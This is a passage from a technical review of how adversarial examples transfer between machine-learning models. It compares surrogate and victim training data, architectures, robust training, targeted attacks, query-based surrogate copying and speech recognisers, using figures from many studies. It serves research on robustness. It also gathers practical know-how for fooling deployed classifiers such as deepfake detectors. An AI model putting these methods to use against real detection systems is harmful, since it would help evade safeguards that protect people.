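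The experiment may understate how much attack success falls when the surrogate's training data comes from another source. The models were fine-tuned from networks already trained on a different task, so those with the same architecture probably started from the same weights. The researchers also removed duplicates within each collection but do not mention checking for photographs that appeared in both.

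Alecci and colleagues conclude that the data source affects transfer, but their statistical test does not measure how much a mismatch reduces it. The test compares attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained victims with attacks in the opposite direction, so both groups have mismatched sources. The paper also reports a significant difference for cats and dogs, even though it describes the two distributions for that task as almost overlapping. On the men-and-women task, attacks on the Google-trained models did better, but this may be because those models were less accurate.

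Class balance had a clearer effect. Victims trained on a 20/80 split were easy to fool on images of the rarer class and very hard to fool on images of the commoner one. Probability theory predicts this. A classifier that estimates probabilities well has

log-odds of a class = log(likelihood ratio of the image) + log(ratio of the classes in the training data)

In the ideal case, changing the split from 50/50 to 20/80 lowers the log-odds of the rarer class by log 4, or about 1.39, for every image. An image that a balanced model assigns to the rarer class with 80% confidence then lies on the decision boundary, while images of the more common class move away from the boundary by the same amount. The imbalance changes the victim's margins but not the direction in which its log-odds change fastest, so a surrogate with the wrong class balance can still provide a good attack direction. In practice,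 the rarer class also had only 875 training images instead of 3,500, which adds sampling noise.

A follow-up study, *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025), added victims trained partly on adversarial or noisy images. In about a fifth of all comparisons, this defence made the victim easier to fool than an ordinary model. For each kind of surrogate–victim pair, the table compares its share of these failures with its share of all pairs.

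| Surrogate and victim | Share of all pairs | Share of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Same source, same architecture | 17% | 9% |
| Different source, same architecture | 17% | 10% |
| Same source, different architecture | 33% | 43% |
| Different source, different architecture | 33% | 38% |

Failures were more likely when the architecture differed, but a different image source had little effect. But most failures involved attacks that had seldom succeeded anyway. When Marchiori and colleagues looked only at stronger attacks, the defence helped much less on the men-and-women task if the image sources differed. This effect was smaller in the two easier tasks.

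Some studies of "cross-dataset" attacks change the images under attack instead of the surrogate's training data. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested five detectors of faked faces, all trained on the same dataset. With a max-norm budget of 9/255, PGD attacks fooled the detector they were computed on 99.6% of the time and the other detectors 89.8% of the time. On images from a second dataset, the rates were 65.1% and 66.7%.

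The surrogates and victims had the same training data throughout, so mismatched training data cannot explain the large drop in the transfer rate. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show how well a surrogate trained on other data would do. The white-box rate fell proportionally more than the transfer rate, so the black-to-white ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.02. A ratio above 1 suggests that the white-box attack, which took only four steps, was too weak on the new images.

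### A controlled comparison of deepfake detectors

The best recent evidence comes from *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, which compares 60 detectors that differ in architecture, pretraining and training data. The researchers pretrained each detector on either ImageNet or face recognition, then trained it on one of four kinds of manipulated face (swapped, re-enacted, edited or entirely synthetic) or on all four together. To isolate the effect of one factor, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, holding the other factors fixed.

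The two attacks were AutoAttack and CW-EOT, both with a max-norm budget of 8/255. CW-EOT averages its objective over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise, and is designed to make the surrogate wrong by a clear margin. Both attacks fooled the surrogate almost every time. The table shows how many percentage points each shared factor added to the transfer rate.

| What surrogate and victim share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
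|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22 | 13 |
| Pretraining | 9 | 21 |
| Kind of manipulated training image | 3 | 19 |

The average transfer rate was only 7% for AutoAttack and 20% for CW-EOT, so an extra 19 points is a large effect. The importance of shared training data therefore depends on the attack. AutoAttack may follow details of the surrogate's boundary that depend on its architecture, while the random transformations in CW-EOT may remove many of these details and leave patterns that come from the data. This explanation is a guess, because the study did not measure gradients or internal features. The study also trained each detector once, so some of the differences between detectors could be due to chance.

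Overlap between the training sets did not ensure that attacks transferred well. The set with all four manipulations contains every edited face in the set of edited faces, but CW-EOT transferred between detectors trained on these two sets only 13% to 14% of the time. The corresponding rates for the other three manipulations were 24% to 34%. A detector trained on all four manipulations may rely more on cues that work for swapped or synthetic faces and less on cues that reveal edits.

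"The same data" also has to include the data used in pretraining. Under CW-EOT, attacks transferred between detectors with the same pretraining succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with 6% to 12% for detectors with different pretraining. Further training apparently leaves many of the original weaknesses in place. An attacker who knows which public model the victim's owner started from may gain as much as one who knows what the owner trained it on afterwards.

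Keeping both the victim's architecture and its training data secret gives limited protection against an attacker with many surrogates. For each victim, the researchers excluded every surrogate that had the same architecture or was trained on all of the victim's manipulated images, which left 30 or 40 surrogates. For an average of 64% of the images, at least one of these surrogates produced an adversarial example that fooled the victim. This is an upper bound on the success of an attacker without feedback, who would not know which example to submit.

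### The same pictures with different labels

In one case that Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues tested in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, a surrogate trained on none of the victim's images did better than one trained on all of them, which suggests that shared images are not what matters. They built two sets of ImageNet photographs, A and B, with 15 broad classes each. Ten classes appeared in both sets, but with different photographs. For example, the bird class included jays and magpies in A, and robins and chickadees in B.

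In the table below, the victim is a DenseNet-121 trained on set B, and the surrogates are ResNet-50s. The attacks are targeted, with a max-norm budget of 16/255. The output attack lowers the surrogate's loss for the target class over ten steps, and the feature attack works on the surrogate's internal layers.

| Surrogate's training data | Output attack | Feature attack | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
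| Set B, the same as the victim | 21.4% | 75.4% | 78.5% |
| Set A, with no images in common | 11.7% | 61.9% | 63.1% |
| All of ImageNet, in 1,000 narrow classes | 3.3% | 45.5% | 36.3% |

ImageNet contains every image in set B, yet the surrogate trained on all of ImageNet did worst with every attack. Its labels were the main difference. A network trained to separate robins from chickadees learns many boundaries between kinds of bird, which don't help in attacking a victim that has a single class for birds. The surrogate trained on set A shared no training images with the victim but had learned a more similar task. Shared images therefore seem to help only to the extent that they make the two models learn similar functions.

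Training the surrogate on separate images made it harder to get a chosen wrong answer from the victim, but it did not reduce untargeted success. With the output attack, the victim's error rose slightly, from 33.5% to 37.8%, when the surrogate was trained on set A instead of set B. A victim trained on set A showed the same pattern.

### Why attacks on internal features lose less

The feature attack needs some preparation. For each chosen layer ℓ of the surrogate and each target class c, the attacker trains a small classifier to estimate the probability p_ℓ(c | x) that an image x belongs to c, using only the layer's output f_ℓ(x). The attack then maximises the average of this quantity over the chosen layers:

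p_ℓ(c | x + δ) + η · ‖f_ℓ(x + δ) − f_ℓ(x)‖₂ / ‖f_ℓ(x)‖₂

The first term makes the image look like the target class at that layer. The second term, weighted by η, moves the layer's output away from what the original image produced. The attacker can choose the layers without access to the victim model by testing attacks between two models of their own.

A network's last layers sort images into its own classes, while earlier layers respond to textures and shapes that many tasks share. An attack on the output therefore depends more on the surrogate's labels than an attack on earlier features does. In the table above, the output attack kept 55% of its success when the surrogate and victim had no images in common, while the feature attack kept 82%. When the surrogate had 1,000 narrow classes, the output attack kept 15% and the feature attack kept 60%.

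One way to test this explanation is to add the output loss to the feature attack. This raised success slightly when the two models had the same or similar classes, but lowered it from 45.5% to 36.3% when the surrogate had 1,000 classes. Inkawhich and colleagues also measured how far each attack moved the models' internal layers towards the target class. The output attack mostly affected the surrogate's last few layers and had little effect anywhere in the victim, while the feature attack changed the middle layers of both models.

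The feature attack still needs a surrogate that has learned enough. Against a victim trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the combined attack had a targeted success rate of only about 12% with surrogates trained on sets A and B. The rate doubled to 24% with a surrogate trained on a larger set with 20 broad classes.

### When the surrogate has never learned the target class

An attacker can sometimes aim for a class that the surrogate does not have. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, the follow-up by Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, used surrogates and victims that had no classes or training images in common. The attacker first submits their own images to the victim and records its outputs. If the victim labels many of the attacker's lizards as snakes, "lizard" can stand in for "snake". The attacker then alters an image so that the surrogate classifies it as a lizard, in the hope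 that the victim will classify it as a snake. This requires some queries, but the attacker does not train on the outputs.

The table gives the average targeted success rate on six victim architectures at a budget of 16/255, with two surrogates attacked together.

| Target class | Stand-in class | Output attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two dog classes | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% |
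| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a strong match between two classes on unaltered images is not enough for a reliable attack. A victim may label ordinary boats as large vehicles but not do the same for an image perturbed to look like a boat. Success also depends heavily on the starting image. When "lizard" was the stand-in for the target class "snake", the feature attack succeeded on 84% of monkey images but only 32% of clothing images.

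Similar attacks can transfer from object classifiers to scene classifiers. With surrogates trained on ImageNet and victims trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, the feature attack made victims classify images as "campsite" 59.5% of the time by using mountain tents as the stand-in class. Using geysers as the stand-in for "hot spring" worked only 6.6% of the time. But in all 20 pairs of classes tested, the feature attack caused errors on more than 75% of images. Even very different domains may therefore share enough features for an untargeted attack, at least with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

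### Training on the victim's own answers

An attacker who lacks suitable data but can query the victim has another option. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* introduced a method that needs only a few real examples:

1. Collect a small set of inputs, such as 100 handwritten digits, and ask the victim to label them.
2. Train a surrogate on those labels.
3. Copy each input and move the copy a fixed step along the sign of the gradient of the surrogate's score for the victim's label.
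4. Ask the victim to label the new inputs, add them to the training set, and return to step 2.

Each round doubles the training set, so 100 digits become 800 after three rounds.

The new labels correct the surrogate where it differs from the victim. In the earlier example, the surrogate's boundary lies at distance 1.0 and the victim's at 1.3. If the attacker queries a point at 1.1, the victim still returns the original label, and training on that label should push the surrogate's boundary past 1.1. A query at 1.4 returns a different label, which should keep the surrogate's boundary below 1.4. The two labels place the victim's boundary between 1.1 and 1.4, and further queries can narrow that range.

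Queries can also distinguish between models that agree on all real data. For example, u + 10v and u − 10v give the same score when v is 0, as it is in all real data, so independent data from the same distribution can't show which one the victim resembles. A single query at u = 1 and v = −0.2 can, because the two models' scores there are −1 and 3.

The surrogates in *Transferability in Machine Learning* were rather rough copies of their victims. After nine rounds, a neural-network surrogate agreed with a neural-network victim on 78% of test digits. Alternating the direction of the step every few rounds raised this to 89%. By comparison, two independently trained networks with 2% error each would agree on at least 96%. Some surrogates did far worse, such as an SVM that matched only 12% of a neural network's answers, little better than guessing among ten digits.

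Attacks with these surrogates still succeeded, but the victim's labels may have contributed less than the success rates suggest. The 96.19% success rate against Amazon's model came from a logistic regression surrogate trained with 800 queries, at a budget of ε = 0.3. Amazon's model was also a logistic regression. In the experiment with separate MNIST subsets, logistic regression surrogates trained without any queries fooled other logistic regression models more than 94% of the time at the same budget. The queries mainly reduced the work of collecting data, since the attacker started with 100 digits instead of 10,000 labelled ones. This agrees with the earlier attack on PDF detectors, where surrogates did about equally well with true labels and with the victim's.

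The victim's answers matter more when the victim is often wrong. Research on copying models separates two goals, which *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) describes as accuracy (doing well on the task) and fidelity (matching the victim's predictions on any input). *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) points out that a faithful copy must also reproduce the victim's mistakes. If the victim is 90% accurate, a copy that is 95% accurate disagrees with it on at least 5% of inputs, while a perfectly faithful copy is also 90% accurate. Fidelity is the more useful goal for a surrogate attack. It matters most on slightly altered inputs, and a test set of ordinary images is a poor measure of how well the models agree on those.

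In the extreme case, the attacker recovers the victim's function exactly. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) reports an attack that did this up to rounding errors in the weights. The researchers ran 20 steps of PGD on the copies, with max-norm budgets of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10, and every adversarial example transferred. Two models that compute the same function have the same boundaries and input gradients, so the black-to-white ratio is 1 however the attacker obtained the surrogate.

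## When the same training data is not enough: architecture, robust training and targeted attacks

Many public image classifiers have learned the same 1,000 ImageNet classes about equally well, but in recent tests a plain attack on one often has almost no effect on another. The usual argument for transfer is therefore incomplete, since it implies that an attacker could use any of these models as a surrogate for any other.

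### Models that agree on every image but share few weaknesses

Wang, Zheng and colleagues took 500 photographs that every model in their comparison classified correctly. They ran ten steps of PGD on a standard ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on three other standard networks: ConvNeXt-B (a newer convolutional design) and two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. Each attack used one surrogate and was built without querying the targets. They also tried six attacks designed to transfer. The most successful, OPS, combines the gradients of many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image.

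| Attack on ResNet-50 | Budget | ResNet-50 (white-box) | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16/255 | 100% | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| PGD | 4/255 | 100% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| OPS | 16/255 | 99.8% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| OPS | 4/255 | 96.4% | 21.8% | 8.2% | 13.0% |
| OPS, targeted | 16/255 | 100% | 20.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |

As in earlier tests on ordinary networks, the untargeted figures are close to the ratio of black-box to white-box success. The average ratio for PGD at 4/255 is only about 0.03. OPS raises it to 0.14 at the same budget and to 0.72 at 16/255. All four networks agree on all 500 unaltered images, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain the low figures.

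The difference between convolutional networks and transformers does not fully explain the results, since ConvNeXt-B is also convolutional and PGD rarely fooled it. The newer networks are usually trained with newer methods too, such as stronger augmentation, and some public versions of the transformers have also been trained on a larger image collection. Hwang and colleagues found that changing the training method alone can sharply reduce transfer. The test by Wang, Zheng and colleagues does not separate the effects of architecture, training method and training data.

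Attacks transfer much better between models from the same architecture family. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) computed adversarial examples on small networks and tested them on larger ones, with perturbations of up to 16/255. Examples from a standard DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of DenseNet-201 from 74.8% to 8.5%, while those from a small vision transformer reduced it only to 34.3%. Against a large vision transformer, examples from the small transformer reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 33.9%, while those from the three convolutional surrogates left it between 44% and 60%.

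Transfer can also be much easier in one direction than in the other. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), six attacks computed on the transformer ViT-B/16 fooled the convolutional Inception-v3 on 67% to 80% of images, but attacks computed on Inception-v3 fooled ViT-B/16 far less often. The difference has to come from something specific to one model, such as the size of the victim's margins or the amount of surrogate-specific detail in the perturbation. Similarity between the models cannot explain it, because the cosine between their gradients and the gap between their boundaries along a given line are the same whichever model is the surrogate.

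### How an attack overfits its surrogate

*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares a transferable perturbation to a model that generalises. An attack overfits when it exploits quirks of its surrogate, much as a model overfits when it learns quirks of its training images. PGD is prone to this because it can follow small variations in the surrogate's loss.

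To see what an attacker can do about it, we can apply the earlier model of a shared part plus noise to the networks' gradients. If the attacker averages the gradients of m surrogates whose noise is unrelated, the shared part stays and the noise mostly cancels. With r again as the squared length of the noise relative to that of the shared part, the cosine with the victim's gradient is about

1 / √((1 + r/m)(1 + r))

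With r = 9, one surrogate gives a cosine of 0.10 and four give 0.18, but adding more can't raise it above 0.32, because averaging removes the surrogates' noise but gives the attacker no information about the victim's. A white-box attacker can use both parts of the victim's gradient.

Most remedies for overfitting are forms of this averaging, though they average over different things. Momentum averages over the steps of the attack. Instead of following the current gradient alone, the attacker follows the sign of a running total:

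mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

where μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Directions that keep changing from step to step cancel, and directions that persist add up. Input transformations average over altered copies of the image, for example after random resizing and padding. If a pattern in the gradient depends on the exact position of the pixels, it changes from copy to copy and fades from the average. An ensemble attack averages over several surrogates, as in the formula. Other methods look for a perturbation at which the surrogate's loss stays high throughout a small neighbourhood, since a narrow peak is more likely to be an accident of one network.

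The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues tested more than a hundred attacks under common settings, with 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. All the attacks in the table used ResNet-50 as a surrogate and fooled it at least 98% of the time.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| With momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
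| With momentum and random resizing | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| With momentum and three more convolutional surrogates | (a surrogate) | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| MEF, which seeks flat regions of the loss | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

The ensemble more than doubled the success rate on both transformers compared with a single surrogate, but the rate on ViT stayed below a third. All four surrogates in the ensemble are convolutional, so they may share details that a transformer lacks, and averaging cannot remove what they have in common.

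Running an attack for longer can make it transfer less well. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks reached their best transfer within ten steps, and that further steps brought no gain and sometimes a loss. This loss doesn't show up in white-box success, because a perturbation that fits the surrogate too closely still fools it.

The two 2026 studies disagree about how well OPS, the best remedy, works. At 16/255, it fooled ViT on 90.6% of images in the benchmark but on 65.0% in the test by Wang, Zheng and colleagues. The benchmark counts images that the victim would have misclassified anyway, but this can explain only a little of the difference, because the plain attack fooled ViT on only 7.5% of images and ViT's ordinary errors are unlikely to be much more common than that. Different versions of the networks are a more likely cause. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that the newer public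 ResNet weights were trained with stronger augmentation and are harder to fool. The choice of weights may matter for surrogates too, since Zhang and colleagues found that some kinds of augmentation made surrogates much worse.

These attacks have also improved less steadily than the papers suggest. In the benchmark, several later gradient-based methods did no better than an older one that their papers had left out of the comparison. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that random resizing and padding, the oldest of the five input transformations they tested, beat the other four once every method could use the same number of copies of the image.

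Two models can share a weakness even when a single attack attempt fails to transfer. In *NAT* (2025), an attack on the internal neurons of a VGG-16 fooled seven transformers 25.0% of the time on average with one query, and 53.5% of the time with 40 queries. This suggests that the first attempt missed some shared weaknesses, although the extra attempts need feedback from the victim and so fall outside the no-query setting.

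### Standard and robust models

Even a shared architecture does not help much if only one of the two models was adversarially trained. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked a standard and a robust ResNet-50 with PGD at 4/255. Examples from the standard network fooled the robust one on 0.4% of images, compared with 32.2% for a white-box attack. Examples from the robust network fooled the standard one on 5.6% of images, compared with 100% for a white-box attack.

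The earlier example with a robust coordinate u and a fragile coordinate v shows how this can happen. Suppose the standard model's score is u + 40v and the robust model's score is u. An average positive input has u = 1 and v = 0.1. The table gives the ℓ₂ length an attack needs along each model's gradient.

| Surrogate | Victim | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (white-box) | 0.125 |
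| Robust | Robust (white-box) | 1 |
| Robust | Standard | 5 |
| Standard | Robust | 40 |

The attack on the standard model uses nearly all of its budget to change v, which has no effect on the robust model. The attack on the robust model changes u, which both models use, but the standard model gives u so little weight that the attack needs 40 times the white-box length. Neither attack transfers with a small budget, but as the budget grows, the attack from the robust surrogate succeeds first.

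Experiments fit this pattern fairly well. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran plain PGD on a robust Swin-B at 16/255, the examples fooled standard networks 78.5% of the time on average, far more often than PGD examples from the standard ResNet-50. *RobustBlack* found the opposite at 4/255, where attacks on a standard ResNet-50 succeeded 35 percentage points more often on average with standard surrogates than with robust ones. The better surrogate for a standard victim therefore depends on the budget and on how robust the surrogate is, since slight adversarial training improved transfer even at 4/255 in earlier experiments.

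Attacks on robust victims tend to work better with robust surrogates, which raised success by 6.4 points on average in *RobustBlack*. For example, Ghost Networks, an attack that randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections, fooled a robust Swin-L on 0.5% of images with a standard surrogate and 8.2% with a robust one. AutoAttack, with full access to the same victim, fooled it on 26%, so the robust surrogate raised the ratio of transfer to white-box success from about 0.02 to 0.31. A defence that blends a robust network with a standard one provides indirect evidence that matching the surrogate to the victim helps. It ranked near the top under AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks from standard surrogates fooled it more often than they fooled lower-ranked defences.

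Robust models resemble one another more than standard models do. Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped whether increasing each pixel value raises the loss, lowers it or has almost no effect, and compared these maps between models. The average cosine similarity was near zero for pairs of standard models and for pairs of one standard and one robust model, but positive for every pair of robust models, even when the architectures differed. The exact values mean little because the maps use the same gradient threshold for every model, although gradient lengths are not comparable between models. But *RobustBlack* reached a similar conclusion from ordinary gradient cosines.

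Despite this resemblance, surrogate attacks fall far short of white-box success. The next table gives the range of ratios for each robust victim under plain PGD attacks built on robust surrogates of the other three designs.

| Robust victim | White-box success, 4/255 | Ratio, 4/255 | White-box success, 16/255 | Ratio, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 0.21–0.23 | 88.2% | 0.39–0.47 |
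| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% | 0.10–0.15 | 63.0% | 0.26–0.31 |
| ViT-B | 42.0% | 0.18–0.32 | 95.2% | 0.39–0.57 |
| Swin-B | 32.4% | 0.11–0.17 | 92.4% | 0.41–0.61 |

The same attack had a ratio of about 0.03 between standard networks at 4/255, so robust training made the models' weaknesses several times more alike, though not identical. Ten steps of PGD is a fairly weak white-box test for a robust model, and a stronger one would lower the ratios further. Between robust models at 4/255, OPS had an average success rate of 5.9%, about the same as PGD's 5.8%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the transfer comes from the models' similarity and depends little on the attack's design.

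Awad and colleagues report much stronger transfer between robust models. They adversarially trained 36 architectures in the same way, then used four standard and four robust surrogates to attack eight standard and eight robust victims. Their attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the photograph. The table gives the victims' average accuracy.

| Surrogates | Robust victims | Standard victims |
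|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |

Robust surrogates did better against both kinds of victim, and they caused robust victims to misclassify roughly four fifths of the images they had originally classified correctly. Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may protect a single model while giving attackers better surrogates for attacking other models.

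The size of this effect depends heavily on the perturbation budgets. The robust models were trained with perturbations of 2/255 but faced attacks of 16/255. White-box PGD at 5/255 already reduced these eight victims to between 6% and 13% accuracy, so at 16/255 they probably had almost no robustness left. As surrogates, they are more like the slightly robust networks that did well in earlier experiments than the strongly robust models in *RobustBlack*. Architecture also mattered among the robust models. Convolutional surrogates reduced convolutional victims to 9% accuracy and the vision transformer to 19%, while the transformer surrogate reduced the convolutional victims to 24%.

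To explain the resemblance, Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels most influenced a DenseNet-121's classification. For a photograph of an ostrich, the robust version relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. Different robust networks may well rely on the same visible parts of an object, although a few pictures only illustrate this idea.

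Attacks transfer far more readily between purifiers, which are meant to clean an image before a classifier sees it, in tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues. They placed each of eight purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50 and attacked it through a ninth, a small diffusion model that removes noise in three steps. At 4/255 the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, including against the undefended network. The choice of surrogate again mattered: against DiffPure, a stronger diffusion purifier, the success rate was 63.6% through the small diffusion model and 7.4% through a simple blur. But the attacker knew the classifier and its weights, and lacked only the purifier. The result therefore shows that keeping a purifier secret offers little protection, but the experiment did not test whether separately trained classifiers share weaknesses.

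### Whether large budgets only damage the image

Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that some of the transfer at 16/255 may come from damage to the images rather than from shared weaknesses. They point to the best attack's fall from 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at 4/255. *RobustBlack* similarly criticises researchers for testing most of the well-known theories of transfer with large budgets and without strong defences.

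The fall alone does not show whether the successes come from a real shared weakness. The linear account predicts the same fall even if they all do, because a poorly aligned surrogate needs a large budget.

A better test is whether images perturbed by up to 16/255 can still be classified. Plain PGD from ResNet-50 can change every pixel as much as OPS can, yet the other networks still classified about 94% of its images correctly, so the size of the perturbation is not enough to cause the failures. Its pattern may be, because perturbations with the same ε can damage an image by very different amounts. Zhao and colleagues found that all 23 transfer attacks they tested were easier to see than PGD at the same max-norm budget.

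Robust victims also help check whether the attacks succeed only by destroying the image content. PGD examples from the robust Swin-B fooled the standard ConvNeXt-B on 68.0% of images at 16/255 but the robust ConvNeXt-B on only 19.8%, so most images still had enough content for a network of the same design to recognise. That explanation is harder to rule out for ViT-B, where the same attack fooled the standard version on 71.4% and the robust version on 54.6%.

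High transfer rates also occur at the strict budget when the designs are close. *RobustBlack* tested LGV, a method that continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate and attacks the resulting series of networks. With a standard WideResNet-50 as the surrogate, LGV fooled a standard ResNet-50 on about 90% of images at 4/255, but a robust ResNet-50 on less than 3%. If the perturbations merely degraded the images, the gap would probably be much smaller, since both targets have the same architecture.

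The objection therefore weakens only some of the older evidence. It applies most strongly to success rates reported at a single very large budget, such as those for attacks on handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, because those rates do not show how much of the success came from shared weaknesses. It applies less to studies that varied the budget or included a control, such as the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues and the random-noise test of Szegedy and colleagues.

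### Why targeted attacks transfer less well

An untargeted attack on a 1,000-class model succeeds if any of the 999 wrong classes outscores the correct one, while a targeted attack requires the chosen class to outscore all 999 others. A perturbation that only partly transfers to the victim may therefore cause a misclassification without producing the chosen class.

In the following invented case, both models give a photograph of a cat the same scores, and the attacker wants the answer "dog".

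| Model | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, original image | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Surrogate, altered image | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Victim, altered image | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The victim model no longer classifies the image as a cat, which would be enough for an untargeted attack, but it outputs "fox" instead of the target class. The small gaps that Tramèr and colleagues measured between models' decision boundaries are therefore weak evidence that targeted attacks will transfer, because the models may assign different classes beyond those boundaries.

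*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) addresses the same problem in reverse. Its attack queries the victim to find a direction that leads to the target class, then uses a surrogate's gradient to improve that direction. In the surrogate, the same direction may lead to another class, because the two models' class regions differ in shape and extent. The method therefore changes the surrogate's target to a wrong class that the direction does reach there.

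The ordinary loss makes matters worse. If zₖ is the surrogate's score for class k and pₖ the probability it assigns, an attacker who lowers the cross-entropy loss for target t moves the image along

(1 − pₜ)∇zₜ − Σ pⱼ∇zⱼ, summed over the other classes j

The first term raises the target's score. The rest lowers the scores of the other classes, especially those the surrogate considers most likely, which may not be the ones the victim considers most likely. The whole expression also shrinks towards zero as the surrogate's probability for the target approaches 1. The logit attack avoids both effects by keeping only ∇zₜ. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), targeted attacks from a ResNet-50 on four transformer-based models succeeded 3.1% of the time with cross-entropy and 9.5% with the logit loss. Combining another loss with fine-tuning of the perturbation gave at best 16.2%.

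Newer attacks have improved on this considerably. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, targeted attacks ran for 300 steps with a perturbation limit of 16/255, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate except where the table lists another model.

| Targeted attack | Success on ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble of four convolutional surrogates | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| CFM, which mixes in internal features of other images | 99.1% | 21.6% | 46.0% |
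| Everywhere | 99.8% | 23.0% | 54.7% |
| L2T, which learns which transformations to apply | 100% | 41.5% | 84.3% |

*Everywhere Attack* (2025) proposes an attack that aims for the target class in many small regions of the image at once. Different networks rely on different parts of an image, so spreading evidence for the target across the whole image makes it more likely that some of it falls in the regions the victim model relies on.

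L2T's result suggests that targeted attacks can transfer much better than Wang, Zheng and colleagues found. The strongest targeted attack in their test averaged 11.7% at 16/255, but they did not include L2T, and the settings they list allow only ten steps. A targeted success rate of 84.3% on Swin is also hard to attribute to image damage, because a damaged image has no particular reason to end up in the class the attacker chose. The two networks must respond to many of the same patterns, and PGD on the surrogate fails to find them.

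At 4/255, however, OPS reached the chosen class only 0.3% of the time on average in the test by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, and every other attack scored zero. Robust training blocks targeted attacks just as effectively. In the benchmark, L2T's targeted success rate on an adversarially trained network was 0.2%, even with the full budget of 16/255.

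## Evidence from speech, malware, vision-language and deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list and accept almost any small change to their input. Speech recognisers, malware detectors and vision-language models each differ in at least one of these ways. Results range from some near-identical models that share hardly any adversarial examples to some closed commercial models that fail on most of the images an outsider prepares.

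### Speech recognisers with identical training

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, trained five speech recognisers with the same architecture, data, settings and random seed, which removed almost every difference between surrogate and victim. An attack on one recogniser still worked on the others only 42% of the time, so similar training was not enough to make attacks transfer reliably.

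The five models agreed on only 92% of recordings, so they were not exact copies. Because the seed was fixed, the remaining differences probably arose because the hardware can add numbers in a different order from run to run.

Each recogniser cuts a one-second recording into short overlapping frames and summarises each frame as features called MFCCs, which describe how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies. A recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next, then assigns a character to each frame. The recogniser then merges repeated characters, so "nniiinne" becomes "nine".

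For these targeted attacks, the researchers took recordings of the digits one to nine that all five models transcribed correctly, and altered each so that the surrogate transcribed it as a different, chosen digit. They set no fixed limit on the perturbation and kept only examples that the surrogate transcribed as the chosen digit with over 99% confidence. The 42% is therefore a fooling rate, but it should be close to the black-to-white ratio, because a white-box attack without a fixed limit should nearly always succeed.

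The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time, trained five new models and repeated the attacks.

| Change to the system | Accuracy | Agreement between models | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 92% | 42% |
| Images of digits, unrolled into one long list, instead of audio | 93% | 92% | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 95% | 94% | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 94% | 91% | 88% |
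| One label for the whole recording | not given | not given | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 92% | 87% | 19% |
| Four digits in a row instead of one | 95% | 86% | 4% |

Accuracy and agreement hardly predict transfer here. Replacing the recurrent layer left both almost unchanged but doubled the transfer rate. In a separate test with ordinary convolutional networks on MNIST, the models agreed on only 89% of images, yet every targeted example transferred. Pairs of models that are equally similar on ordinary inputs can therefore share very different numbers of weaknesses, depending on how the models process the input and what they output.

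If each digit transfers independently 42% of the time, all four will transfer 0.42⁴ of the time, or about 3%. The fall from 42% to 4% for four digits can therefore occur without the models being any less alike. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two successes in a million, or 15% with the convolutional version's 88% rate. An attacker who only wants a wrong transcript needs to change just one word, but the study did not measure untargeted transfer.

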